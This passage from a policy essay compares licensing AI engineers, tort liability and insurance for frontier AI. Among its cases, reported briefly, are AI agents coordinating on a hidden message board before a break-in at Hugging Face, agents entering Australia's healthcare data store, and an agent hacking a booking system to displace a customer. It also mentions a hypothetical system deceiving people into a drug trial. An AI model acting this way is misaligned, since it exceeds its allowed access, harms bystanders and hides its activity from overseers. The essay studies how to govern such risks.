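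A licensed engineer's refusal would matter most when management wanted to go ahead with a launch. Companies do sometimes stop launches themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. But OpenAI had chosen those tests and could have launched the model anyway.

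### The objections

The most serious objection for frontier AI is the ACM's old one, that a board cannot punish engineers for departing from safe practice if nobody knows what safe practice is. In the shorter *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) replied that standards can start crude and improve. They can forbid the worst mistakes long before anyone can describe the best work. Her example is building models without understanding the basic statistics required, which a board could prohibit now. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work, and lawyers and accountants also use judgement that no manual captures.

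Robinson's essay partly supports the case for licensing. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote. A profession could adopt those habits before the science of AI is solved, but it would have no existing method to borrow for making a highly capable model safe. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. On that problem, an honest professional body could tell its members to refuse the work, or to do it only under tight restrictions, but it could not certify that anyone had done it safely.

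An engineer who refuses an order at one frontier developer also has only a few other places to do similar work, and a licence does not oblige any of them to hire her. Sharma answers that a licence is portable, so a licensed engineer can start her own company and show investors a credential that doesn't depend on her old employer's name. That is plausible for a small medical AI firm, but much less so for a company building frontier models, given the cost of computing. The Dublin proposal's protection against dismissal would help more, since it lets the engineer keep her job.

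A few employers could dominate the profession. Most of the people qualified to write standards for frontier training work for the companies that would have to follow them, and many would be reluctant to prohibit their own firms' methods. Public members of a licensing board could resist this only if they had technical advice from outside those companies.

Large teams make it hard to say who was responsible. Sharma bases her answer on the 1981 collapse of walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe design change by word of mouth, assuming a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would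 apply the same rule to whoever gives an AI product its final approval, making that person responsible for everything from the data to the safety tests.

This rule is harder to apply to AI agents than to a big team. O'Sullivan reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating through a hidden message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and that roughly 700 joined in. An agent has no licence that could be revoked, so the duty would fall on the engineer who let it run. Yet OpenAI's staff took months to understand the traffic they had seen. In another case, O'Sullivan writes, OpenAI agents got into Australia's store of healthcare data in June, and the company said it discovered this only in August.

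Ending an engineer's career over events she had no way to see would be harsh. The seal rule could still help before anything goes wrong, because an engineer who must answer for a thousand agents has a strong reason to refuse to start them without better monitoring. A fair tribunal would ask whether she had insisted on better monitoring, and would need to know what monitoring was possible at the time.

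Licensing also keeps people out of a profession. Nearly a third of American workers need a licence, and states require on average ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. Sharma accepts that many licensing rules protect the people already in the trade. She would put as many non-practitioners as practising engineers on the AI board, and could give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition. She also relies on the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling against North Carolina's dental board, which had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. The court held that a state board can face antitrust lawsuits if the state does not actively supervise it. But Sharma's board would be federal, so it is unclear how much the ruling would restrain it.

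Her safeguards give outsiders and a federal agency power over the board. The more power they hold, the less the profession governs itself and the more the arrangement resembles the government regulation that she thinks is too slow and too easily captured. A polycentric system can accept this because it doesn't need the profession to be fully self-governing. The American medical boards' reputation for lenient discipline is a reason not to let AI engineers be the only judges of one another.

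A company could also move the work to a country that requires no licence. The Dublin group's version handles this better than Sharma's, because a state can require a licensed signature on any system sold within its borders, wherever the company trained it. European regulators in some professions must already warn their counterparts in other member states when they restrict or ban someone, so that person cannot simply start practising again in another member state. Neither measure covers a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. Another difficulty is the time required, since Sharma expects professionalisation to take years.

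### Licensing the builders and licensing the users

A medical board's power over AI comes from its power over doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards, advised in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the decisions she makes with it. If she relies on a bad tool and harms a patient, the board can discipline her. This gives doctors a reason to ask for evidence that a product works before they use it, and a developer without that evidence may lose sales. The board can discipline doctors without agreement on how to train a model safely, because it only has to judge whether the doctor treated her patient properly.

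The AI tools built for COVID cast doubt on how well licensed doctors can guard against faulty AI. The makers of one system for reading lung scans reported that sixteen hospitals were using it to screen 1,300 patients a day. Those hospitals employed licensed doctors, but in the rush of 2020 hospitals adopted such tools before anyone had shown that the tools were ready. Doctors could see what a tool concluded about a patient but could not easily see the poor data and weak methods behind it, and a medical board has no authority to make a developer reveal them.

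A profession can also forbid its members to take part in something. Sharma notes that organised medicine did this with executions. American states have continued to execute prisoners because they can use staff who are not doctors. A ban by a medical body would hurt the maker of a diagnostic tool far more, since hospitals can't easily replace their doctors. It would hardly affect a developer training a general model, who doesn't need doctors' permission to start and can sell to many other customers.

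Only a licence for AI engineers would place a professional duty on someone who takes part in training the system. That licence could still work together with the licences of professionals who use AI tools. If a medical board found a dangerous flaw in a tool, it could discipline the doctor who ignored the flaw and then file a complaint against the engineer who had approved the tool.

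## The view that courts and liability law should do the main work

Supporters of liability law think governments can make AI developers careful by making them pay for the harm their models do. They think this can work even if the government doesn't know what unsafe engineering looks like, which a licensing board has to know before it can punish anyone for it. Gabriel Weil, now a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He wants lawsuits to be the main tool of AI policy, with regulation filling the gaps. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who wanted regulation to be the main tool and lawsuits to fill the gaps.

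### How the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on another month of safety tests, which would cut the chance of its model doing $1 billion of damage to strangers from 5 percent to 1 percent. On average the tests save the strangers $40 million, so they are worth running. But the developer pays for the tests and gets none of the saving. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality. If the developer expects a court to make it pay for the damage, the $40 million becomes its own saving and it runs the tests, even if no one ever sues.

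Weil thinks liability can work without a regulator who understands the models, because nobody outside the company has to know which tests to run. The developer knows its own model best, and it has a reason to use that knowledge if mistakes cost it money. Officials would know less, and he expects some of their rules to be too strict and others too lax. Officials are also better at enforcing established precautions than at getting companies to look for new ones, which are needed because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe.

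Weil prefers a tax to lawsuits for greenhouse gases, because officials can measure emissions but can rarely trace a particular harm to a particular emission. With AI, no tax official could measure how much risk a training run adds, but investigators can often trace an accident to one model and its developer.

Liability also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being more careful than rivals, because all developers within reach of the same courts face the same liability for the same risk. Developers in other countries may not face that liability. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but admits that it may not be feasible.

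This assumes that managers take seriously a loss that may never happen. Van der Merwe and his colleagues worry that some would carelessly go ahead anyway. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to accept the risk first.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

The strength of the threat of liability depends on what a victim has to prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. In a hypothetical case of misuse, a criminal uses prompts to get around a model's safeguards and has it write software that wipes a clinic's records.

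To win a negligence case, the clinic or the bumped customer would have to name a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and that would have prevented the harm. Weil expects this to be very difficult. He explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current American law, declining to build the model does not count as such a precaution. A company that takes every known precaution with a system nobody can fully control would therefore owe nothing.

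However, developers cannot defend themselves just by showing that their rivals do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could likewise find a developer careless for not doing cheap monitoring, even if no other developer does it. Under Bryan Choi's proposal to treat programmers as professionals, courts would defer to custom and so could not make such a finding.

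Under product liability, a seller pays for injuries caused by a defective product, in principle even if the seller was careful. But when the alleged defect is in the design, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible, which brings back much of the question of whether the seller was careful. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) warns that language models may not fit this test, because no programmer wrote the harmful output. Victims must also persuade the court that a model is a product, and American courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products or services. In New York, victims may also need to show a physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites a federal court there that dismissed claims about gambling addiction because there was no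 physical injury, and a claim over a lost place in a fitness class would fail for the same reason.

Strict liability is simpler, because taking care is no defence. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, meaning uncommon ones that stay very risky even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to a neighbour's pet tiger and thinks training and releasing unpredictable AI could qualify as abnormally dangerous. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to agree if they see AI as socially useful. A legislature could still impose strict liability.

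| Rule | An agent hacks a booking system on its own | A criminal uses a model to attack a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer pays if a reasonable test or limit would have prevented it | The developer pays if it left out reasonable safeguards against misuse it should have foreseen |
| Product liability | The developer pays if the design was defective and the law covers this kind of loss | The developer pays if weak safeguards count as a defect, though it can blame the criminal |
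| Strict liability | The developer pays | The developer pays if the court sees the attack as part of the danger it created |

Weil prefers strict liability. He thinks courts would find it easier to apply than negligence, because no judge or jury would have to decide what reasonable care means in training a model. Strict liability would also give developers a reason to go beyond accepted precautions, which negligence does not.

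Van der Merwe and his colleagues worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer earns most of the benefits. But a model that speeds up medical research may mostly help people outside the company, and a company that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefit would do too little of this work. Weil would correct this with grants and prizes. Officials would then have to decide which AI work deserves them, and he doubts that officials understand AI well enough to regulate it.

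### Damages for near misses

These rules deter developers only from causing harm that they could pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which no one could compensate the victims. Weil would have courts charge a developer for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident shows that the developer had been taking that risk. The developer would pay punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's own loss.

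Suppose a developer releases agents without good monitoring, and this carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe that the developer could not pay for and a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million accident that it could. On average, the catastrophe costs the world $100 million and the accident costs $500,000. A developer that expects to pay only ordinary damages counts just the $500,000, so it won't spend $30 million on monitoring that would remove both risks.

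If the court adds punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, which is one time in 100, the award has to be 100 times $100 million, or $10 billion. The developer's expected loss is then $100.5 million, the full cost of what it is doing, and the monitoring costs much less than that.

A developer might try to escape by preventing only the small accidents. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula meant to stop this. One victim's punitive damages are:

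S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the average uncollectable loss, here $100 million. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total payable loss that the developer should have expected on average. EP measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that figure across all payable harms. If EP and EA are equal, the example gives $100 million × ($50 million ÷ $0.5 million), which is again $10 billion.

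If the developer halves the chance of the small accident but leaves the chance of the catastrophe unchanged, CT also halves and the award doubles to $20 billion. The developer's average bill for punitive damages stays at $100 million, so it gains almost nothing. It can lower that bill only by making the catastrophe less likely or by preventing every payable accident. The second option is a weakness, because a developer that managed it would pay nothing for the catastrophe it still risked.

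Weil's example leaves out part of this calculation. He imagines an AI system that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each participant $20 million in punitive damages, or $2 billion in all. That is the right sum only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the total award should be $20 billion.

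To set the award, a court would have to estimate:

- the size and chance of the catastrophe, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model
- the chance of the smaller accident at that same time
- the victim's actual loss, which juries estimate routinely
- how far precautions against the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

The chance of catastrophe is the hardest of these to estimate. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the model is capable of each and how likely it would be to act that way. If the jury in the monitoring example believed the chance was 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

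Weil replies that regulators have to guess at the same risk earlier, without the evidence a jury gets from how the model failed. But a regulator only has to judge whether the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 33,000, which is enough to justify ordering the $30 million of monitoring, whereas a jury has to pick a specific number. Weil's scheme also needs expert witnesses who understand the models, though it may not need a permanent agency that does.

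American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have been reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the example, $10 billion is 200 times the loss. Weil knows of no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that did not happen, and he thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to allow such an award.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a plausible test case. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, observes that weakened safeguards and failed containment caused it and would also be involved in the worst scenarios. But his scheme depends on near misses like this one, and he concedes that developers who don't expect near misses may still take too much risk.

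### Washington's preference for liability

The Trump administration has taken up part of this argument. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify a penalty.

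In March, however, the White House had asked Congress to limit developers' liability. Sacks helped prepare that plan, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* reports that the plan advised against letting states make a developer pay when someone else uses its model to break the law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes the plan as a shield against lawsuits.

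The two positions are compatible if developers are responsible for what their agents do on their own and criminals for misuse. But American tort law is mostly state law, so if Congress stopped the states from applying it to AI developers, much of the liability that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on would disappear.

### The American cases

Most of the best-known lawsuits are about chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 the judge let Garcia's product liability claims go ahead, though Futurism reports that the judge dismissed a claim for intentionally causing emotional distress. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's complaint was about its design. She was also not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

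In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case before trial (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026). Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October. Its collapse can't be attributed to the courts alone, because the company also had weak revenue (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026).

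OpenAI faces many more suits. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve cases together in San Francisco. A federal court is separately hearing a claim that ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause that case because a state court was already hearing one about the mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything.

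State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June, and it tried to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa's claim matters most for frontier oversight because it concerns what a developer does before it sells anything.

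The families' cases in San Francisco were still going on at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. A social media case gives a hint of what juries might do. In March 2026, jurors found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports. An award that small matters to companies of their size only if thousands of similar claims follow.

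### The European directives

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including AI and other software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

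The European Commission had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, but dropped it in early 2025. According to Material Tech's *Who's Liable for AI Harms*, the directive would have let consumers sue over harm caused by the fault or omission of an AI system's developer, provider or user. Without it, Europeans whose losses fall outside the product rules must rely on national negligence law.

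### Objections to relying on courts

Lawsuits are slow compared with AI development. Garcia's case took fifteen months to settle. In San Francisco, the judge did not approve the families' team of lead lawyers until August 2026 (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), a year after the Raines sued. Developers release several new models in that time.

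Weil answers that companies respond to the damages they expect to pay, so damages can still deter them even when paid late, if the rule is clear. He would have legislatures set the rule in advance, because judges can't announce one before a case reaches them. Courts can also issue quick orders. In April 2026 a woman who feared her ex-boyfriend asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off ChatGPT. Her lawyer said the judge acted in less than one business day, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and blocking one user is much simpler than deciding whether a developer should stop a training run. Slowness remains a strong objection until legislatures act, because developers are still waiting for courts to decide what they owe.

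Settlements can also keep other developers from learning from a case. Garcia's case ended without a jury deciding whether the chatbot's design was defective or had caused her son's death, and competitors cannot see what the settlement cost. Still, a defendant settles for roughly what it fears losing at trial, so a private settlement can deter the company that pays it. The judge's earlier ruling is public, and lawyers can cite it in later cases. State attorneys general may do more to set an example, since they usually announce their settlements. Secrecy would undermine Weil's near-miss damages more, because every developer could use the jury's estimate of the catastrophic risk.

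Responsibility for harm caused by an AI agent may be divided among the company that trained the model, the cloud company that hosts it, the business that adapted it and the user who gave it a task. Each can blame the others. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it when their choices contribute to the harm.

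That suits the fitness class case, because the user asked only for a place in the class, not for the agent to hack anything, and the developer had the best chance to train the agent to stay within limits. When a criminal misuses a model, the criminal deserves most of the blame. But victims may never find him, or he may have no money, so excusing the developer entirely would often leave them with nothing. It would also give the developer less reason to maintain safeguards. But making the developer pay for everything would give businesses that deploy agents less reason to supervise them.

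The last difficulty is that the law is unsettled on what care developers owe, and to whom. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general is suing OpenAI under existing law but also wants a new statute with heavy fines for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, as Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports. This suggests he doubts existing law is enough.

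Calo expects negligence law to improve AI safety anyway, as he thinks it has in computer security. Lior adds that a court does not always need to understand a model to find fault. The fact that a self-driving car ran a red light, for example, may be enough. Kierans and colleagues argue that judges can also draw on voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, when deciding what care was reasonable.

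These replies are most convincing for familiar kinds of harm. A judge can recognise that a driver ran a red light, but has no equally obvious sign that a developer trained a frontier model carelessly. Strict liability would avoid the question of carelessness, if courts or legislatures adopted it. For now, courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, and they may reach different conclusions. Overseers in a polycentric system can learn from such disagreements, but until higher courts or legislators resolve them, a developer may owe damages in Iowa for conduct that a court in Kansas considers reasonable.

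## The view that insurers should set and enforce safety conditions

Courts decide who pays after an accident. A developer that fears their decisions can buy liability insurance, which gives the insurer a financial reason to prevent accidents. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue made an influential case for relying on this incentive. They argued that insurers are sometimes better than governments at gathering the information that safety rules need. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, adds that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while regulators' pay doesn't depend on their results.

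### From application to renewal

If a frontier developer applied for $1 billion of liability cover, the insurer would first decide whether to accept the risk and on what terms, a process called underwriting. Its staff might ask how capable the next model will be, who will use it, and how the developer contains its AI agents during tests.

Insurers that agree to cover a developer set a premium. An insurer that estimates a 2 percent chance each year of paying out the full $1 billion expects to pay $20 million a year, and charges somewhat more. If better containment would halve that chance, the insurer can take $10 million off the premium. The developer then has a reason to pay for containment this year, even if its managers rarely think about lawsuits that may never come.

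The policy will usually have a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the developer pays itself. With a $50 million deductible, the developer still loses a painful sum in any serious accident.

Insurers can also monitor their policyholders. Car insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drive, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study in which drivers who accepted became 30 percent safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power stations, employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants, and their findings affect the premium.

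Insurers can make some precautions a condition of cover. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that lets agents reach the internet during security tests, or demand a repair halfway through the year. After an accident, the insurer investigates the claim and can refuse to pay if the developer switched off monitoring it had promised to keep running. That punishes the developer but may leave the victim with nothing, unless the law makes the insurer pay the victim first and recover the money from the developer later. When the policy ends, the insurer can raise the price or refuse to renew.

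All these powers come from a contract. A developer that can do without insurance can reject the terms, so most of the proposals for frontier AI include some legal duty to insure.

### Wiring, boilers and cars

Supporters point to older technologies that insurers helped to make safer. In 1894, fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, a testing laboratory, because electricity was new and they had to pay for fire damage. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy electrical products are usually the ones at risk from them, so they want honest tests. Frontier AI could harm people who never bought it, so he would have its testers answer to whoever pays for the damage, as the laboratory originally did.

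Insurers also built the inspection systems for boilers and pressure vessels. In 1959, American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rated how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal government did. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that its ratings and the campaign for airbags contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But the institute existed for less than half of that century, and better roads and emergency medicine also saved lives. Trout's own paper cites research that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, so insurers may have made cars safer while also making some drivers less careful.

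Workers' compensation is a closer match for what Trout wants. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how American states made employers clearly liable for injuries at work in the 1910s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The liability came first, and insurers have no reason to inspect companies if they never have to pay claims. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025) similarly say that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of harm unless they are liable for it.

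### Does insurance only repair its own damage?

In 2022, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that enthusiasts expect far too much of insurers. Insurance creates moral hazard, and most of what insurers do about safety only limits it. For example, a gas fitter might test every joint before she has insurance, but only half of them once she is insured. If her insurer's inspections bring her back up to three-quarters, they have helped, but her neighbours are still less safe than before she bought the policy.

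Abraham and Schwarcz made a similar point about deductibles, which they regarded as an absence of insurance rather than a way of making it safer. They also doubted that competing insurers would invest in prevention. An insurer that pays to make a client safer can lose that client to a rival, which offers a lower price because the client is now a better risk and the rival spent nothing on the improvement.

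Trout accepts that moral hazard is real, and asks how careful the policyholder was before being insured. An insurer cannot improve on a fitter who already tested every joint, but a fitter who tested only a quarter of them might test more under an insurer's supervision than she did alone. Trout therefore looks first for distortions, meaning reasons why a company takes too little care without insurance, and then for signs that an insurer would increase that care by more than its cover reduces it.

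The best-known distortion arises when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose a start-up has $500 million in assets and runs a 1 percent yearly risk of doing $2 billion of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $5 million. It won't spend $10 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk. If the law requires it to carry $2 billion of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $20 million a year, and the precaution becomes worth buying. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it.

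Trout finds several more distortions at frontier developers. They are racing for a market that may have few winners, while an insurer has no stake in which of its clients wins. Safety research also benefits rivals who did not pay for it. One serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, but each company would prefer the others to bear the cost of preventing it. Young companies tend to have overconfident founders, and the company most willing to go ahead is likely the one that most underestimates the danger.

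He expects insurers to improve safety little when the victims are customers, because a company with a dangerous product also loses sales. He sees more room for insurers to help when the victims are outsiders. His example, written before the 2026 break-ins, is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

Whether insurers take up this opportunity depends on four things:

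- The policyholder. Insurers take more trouble over a few large companies than over thousands of small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.
- The risk. With small, frequent losses an insurer can wait and learn from the claims, but one huge loss could ruin it, so it has to study the danger beforehand. Trout reads the research on pollution this way: cover for small leaks sometimes made pollution worse, while cover for large spills seems to have reduced them. Insurers do badly with harms that appear decades later, such as asbestos disease, and with criminals who change their methods.
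- The insurer. Specialists know their clients' business, and in a mutual insurer the owners are the people who benefit from fewer accidents. Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.
- The market. An insurer without competitors keeps the benefit of its own safety research.

Trout warns that a monopoly insurer might prefer an industry's usual practice to stay poor, because courts often judge a company against that practice under negligence law. He therefore thinks that regulation by insurance works best with strict liability.

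### A narrow duty to insure

Trout compares a badly designed legal duty to insure with a better one.

| | Broad duty | Narrow duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and the businesses that use their models | Only the few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Almost anything, though insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure |
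| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including a pure captive | Only financially strong insurers, and no pure captives |
| What Trout expects | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | A specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

A pure captive is an insurer owned by the single firm it covers. Google and Microsoft already have them. The premium stays within the corporate group, and the captive's managers answer to the company whose risks they are supposed to question. Trout thinks a captive would do almost nothing about the race between developers. It would also leave smaller developers struggling to find cover, because they cannot afford to insure themselves.

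If the law bans captives, other insurers have to sell the cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes how insurers are already withdrawing from AI risks. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and mostly to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

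Trout would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members and so costs them less. If they refused, the government could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which it requires ordinary insurers to cover a risk together. He expects such a pool to charge more and do less about safety than a mutual. In the nuclear industry, American Nuclear Insurers is a pool and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is a mutual.

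### Weil's insurer as verifier

In July 2026 Weil proposed requiring developers to buy insurance from ordinary insurers. He was answering people who want developers to choose and pay private verifiers. He argues that a verifier who depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to pass its model and loses little if the model later does harm, whereas an insurer has to pay for that harm.

Under this plan, the government would only set the minimum cover for different kinds of AI work and check that insurers had enough money and treated clients properly, as it already does for other insurance. Insurers would judge the models. They could hire the same experts a verifier would, or pay an outside firm, which would then answer to them rather than to the developer.

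An insurer would base its premium on how much computing power went into training, the results of safety and capability tests, and how widely the developer planned to release the model. Insurers charge more when they can't tell how large a risk is, so a secretive developer would pay more and could lower its premium by disclosing more. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses. He would consider the system to be working if a developer had to slow down because it couldn't afford the premium.

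Models change much faster than ordinary insured property. Weil would therefore insure the developer's whole operation for a year at a time, and make certain events trigger a fresh assessment:

- a new frontier training run
- a decision to release a model's weights
- the discovery of abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

The existing policy would still cover smaller updates, which the insurer would keep monitoring. The first trigger matters because it could bring in an outsider before a dangerous model exists, which a lawsuit can rarely do.

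Buying insurance would not protect the developer from lawsuits. Weil also concedes that an insurer could not pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe and may leave that risk out of its premiums. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of the extreme risks. But he expects the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents, to reduce the extreme risks too.

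### An insurer that the developers own

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier AI developers insure one another through a mutual. They complain that lawyers settle most cases without experts finding out what went wrong. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research.

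All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up that Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani founded. It develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need, so wider use of AI insurance would probably bring it customers. Trout says he finished his research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

In Trout's earlier account of the mutual, each developer pays a premium based on the risk and amount of its work. No single member controls the board. Developers could lend the mutual engineers, as nuclear operators have done in their industry, which would help with the shortage of experts outside the companies. American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not shut out a competitor arbitrarily.

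If five developers share losses equally and one causes $2 billion of damage, each pays $400 million. The developer at fault bears only a fifth of the cost, which creates moral hazard. But its four rivals together pay the other $1.6 billion, so the developers have a strong reason to inspect one another. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, engineers from competing companies could examine what happened, with their own employers' money at stake.

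Insurers have set and enforced safety conditions in shipping since the nineteenth century. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, explains that a British law of 1854 exposed shipowners to large new claims, which ordinary insurers did not want to cover. The owners formed the first of their mutual insurance clubs in 1855. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share any claim above $10 million. A member must meet its club's safety rules and train its crews, or the club can charge it more or refuse cover. Fierce competitors can also cooperate through mutuals, as many of the largest American law firms do (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

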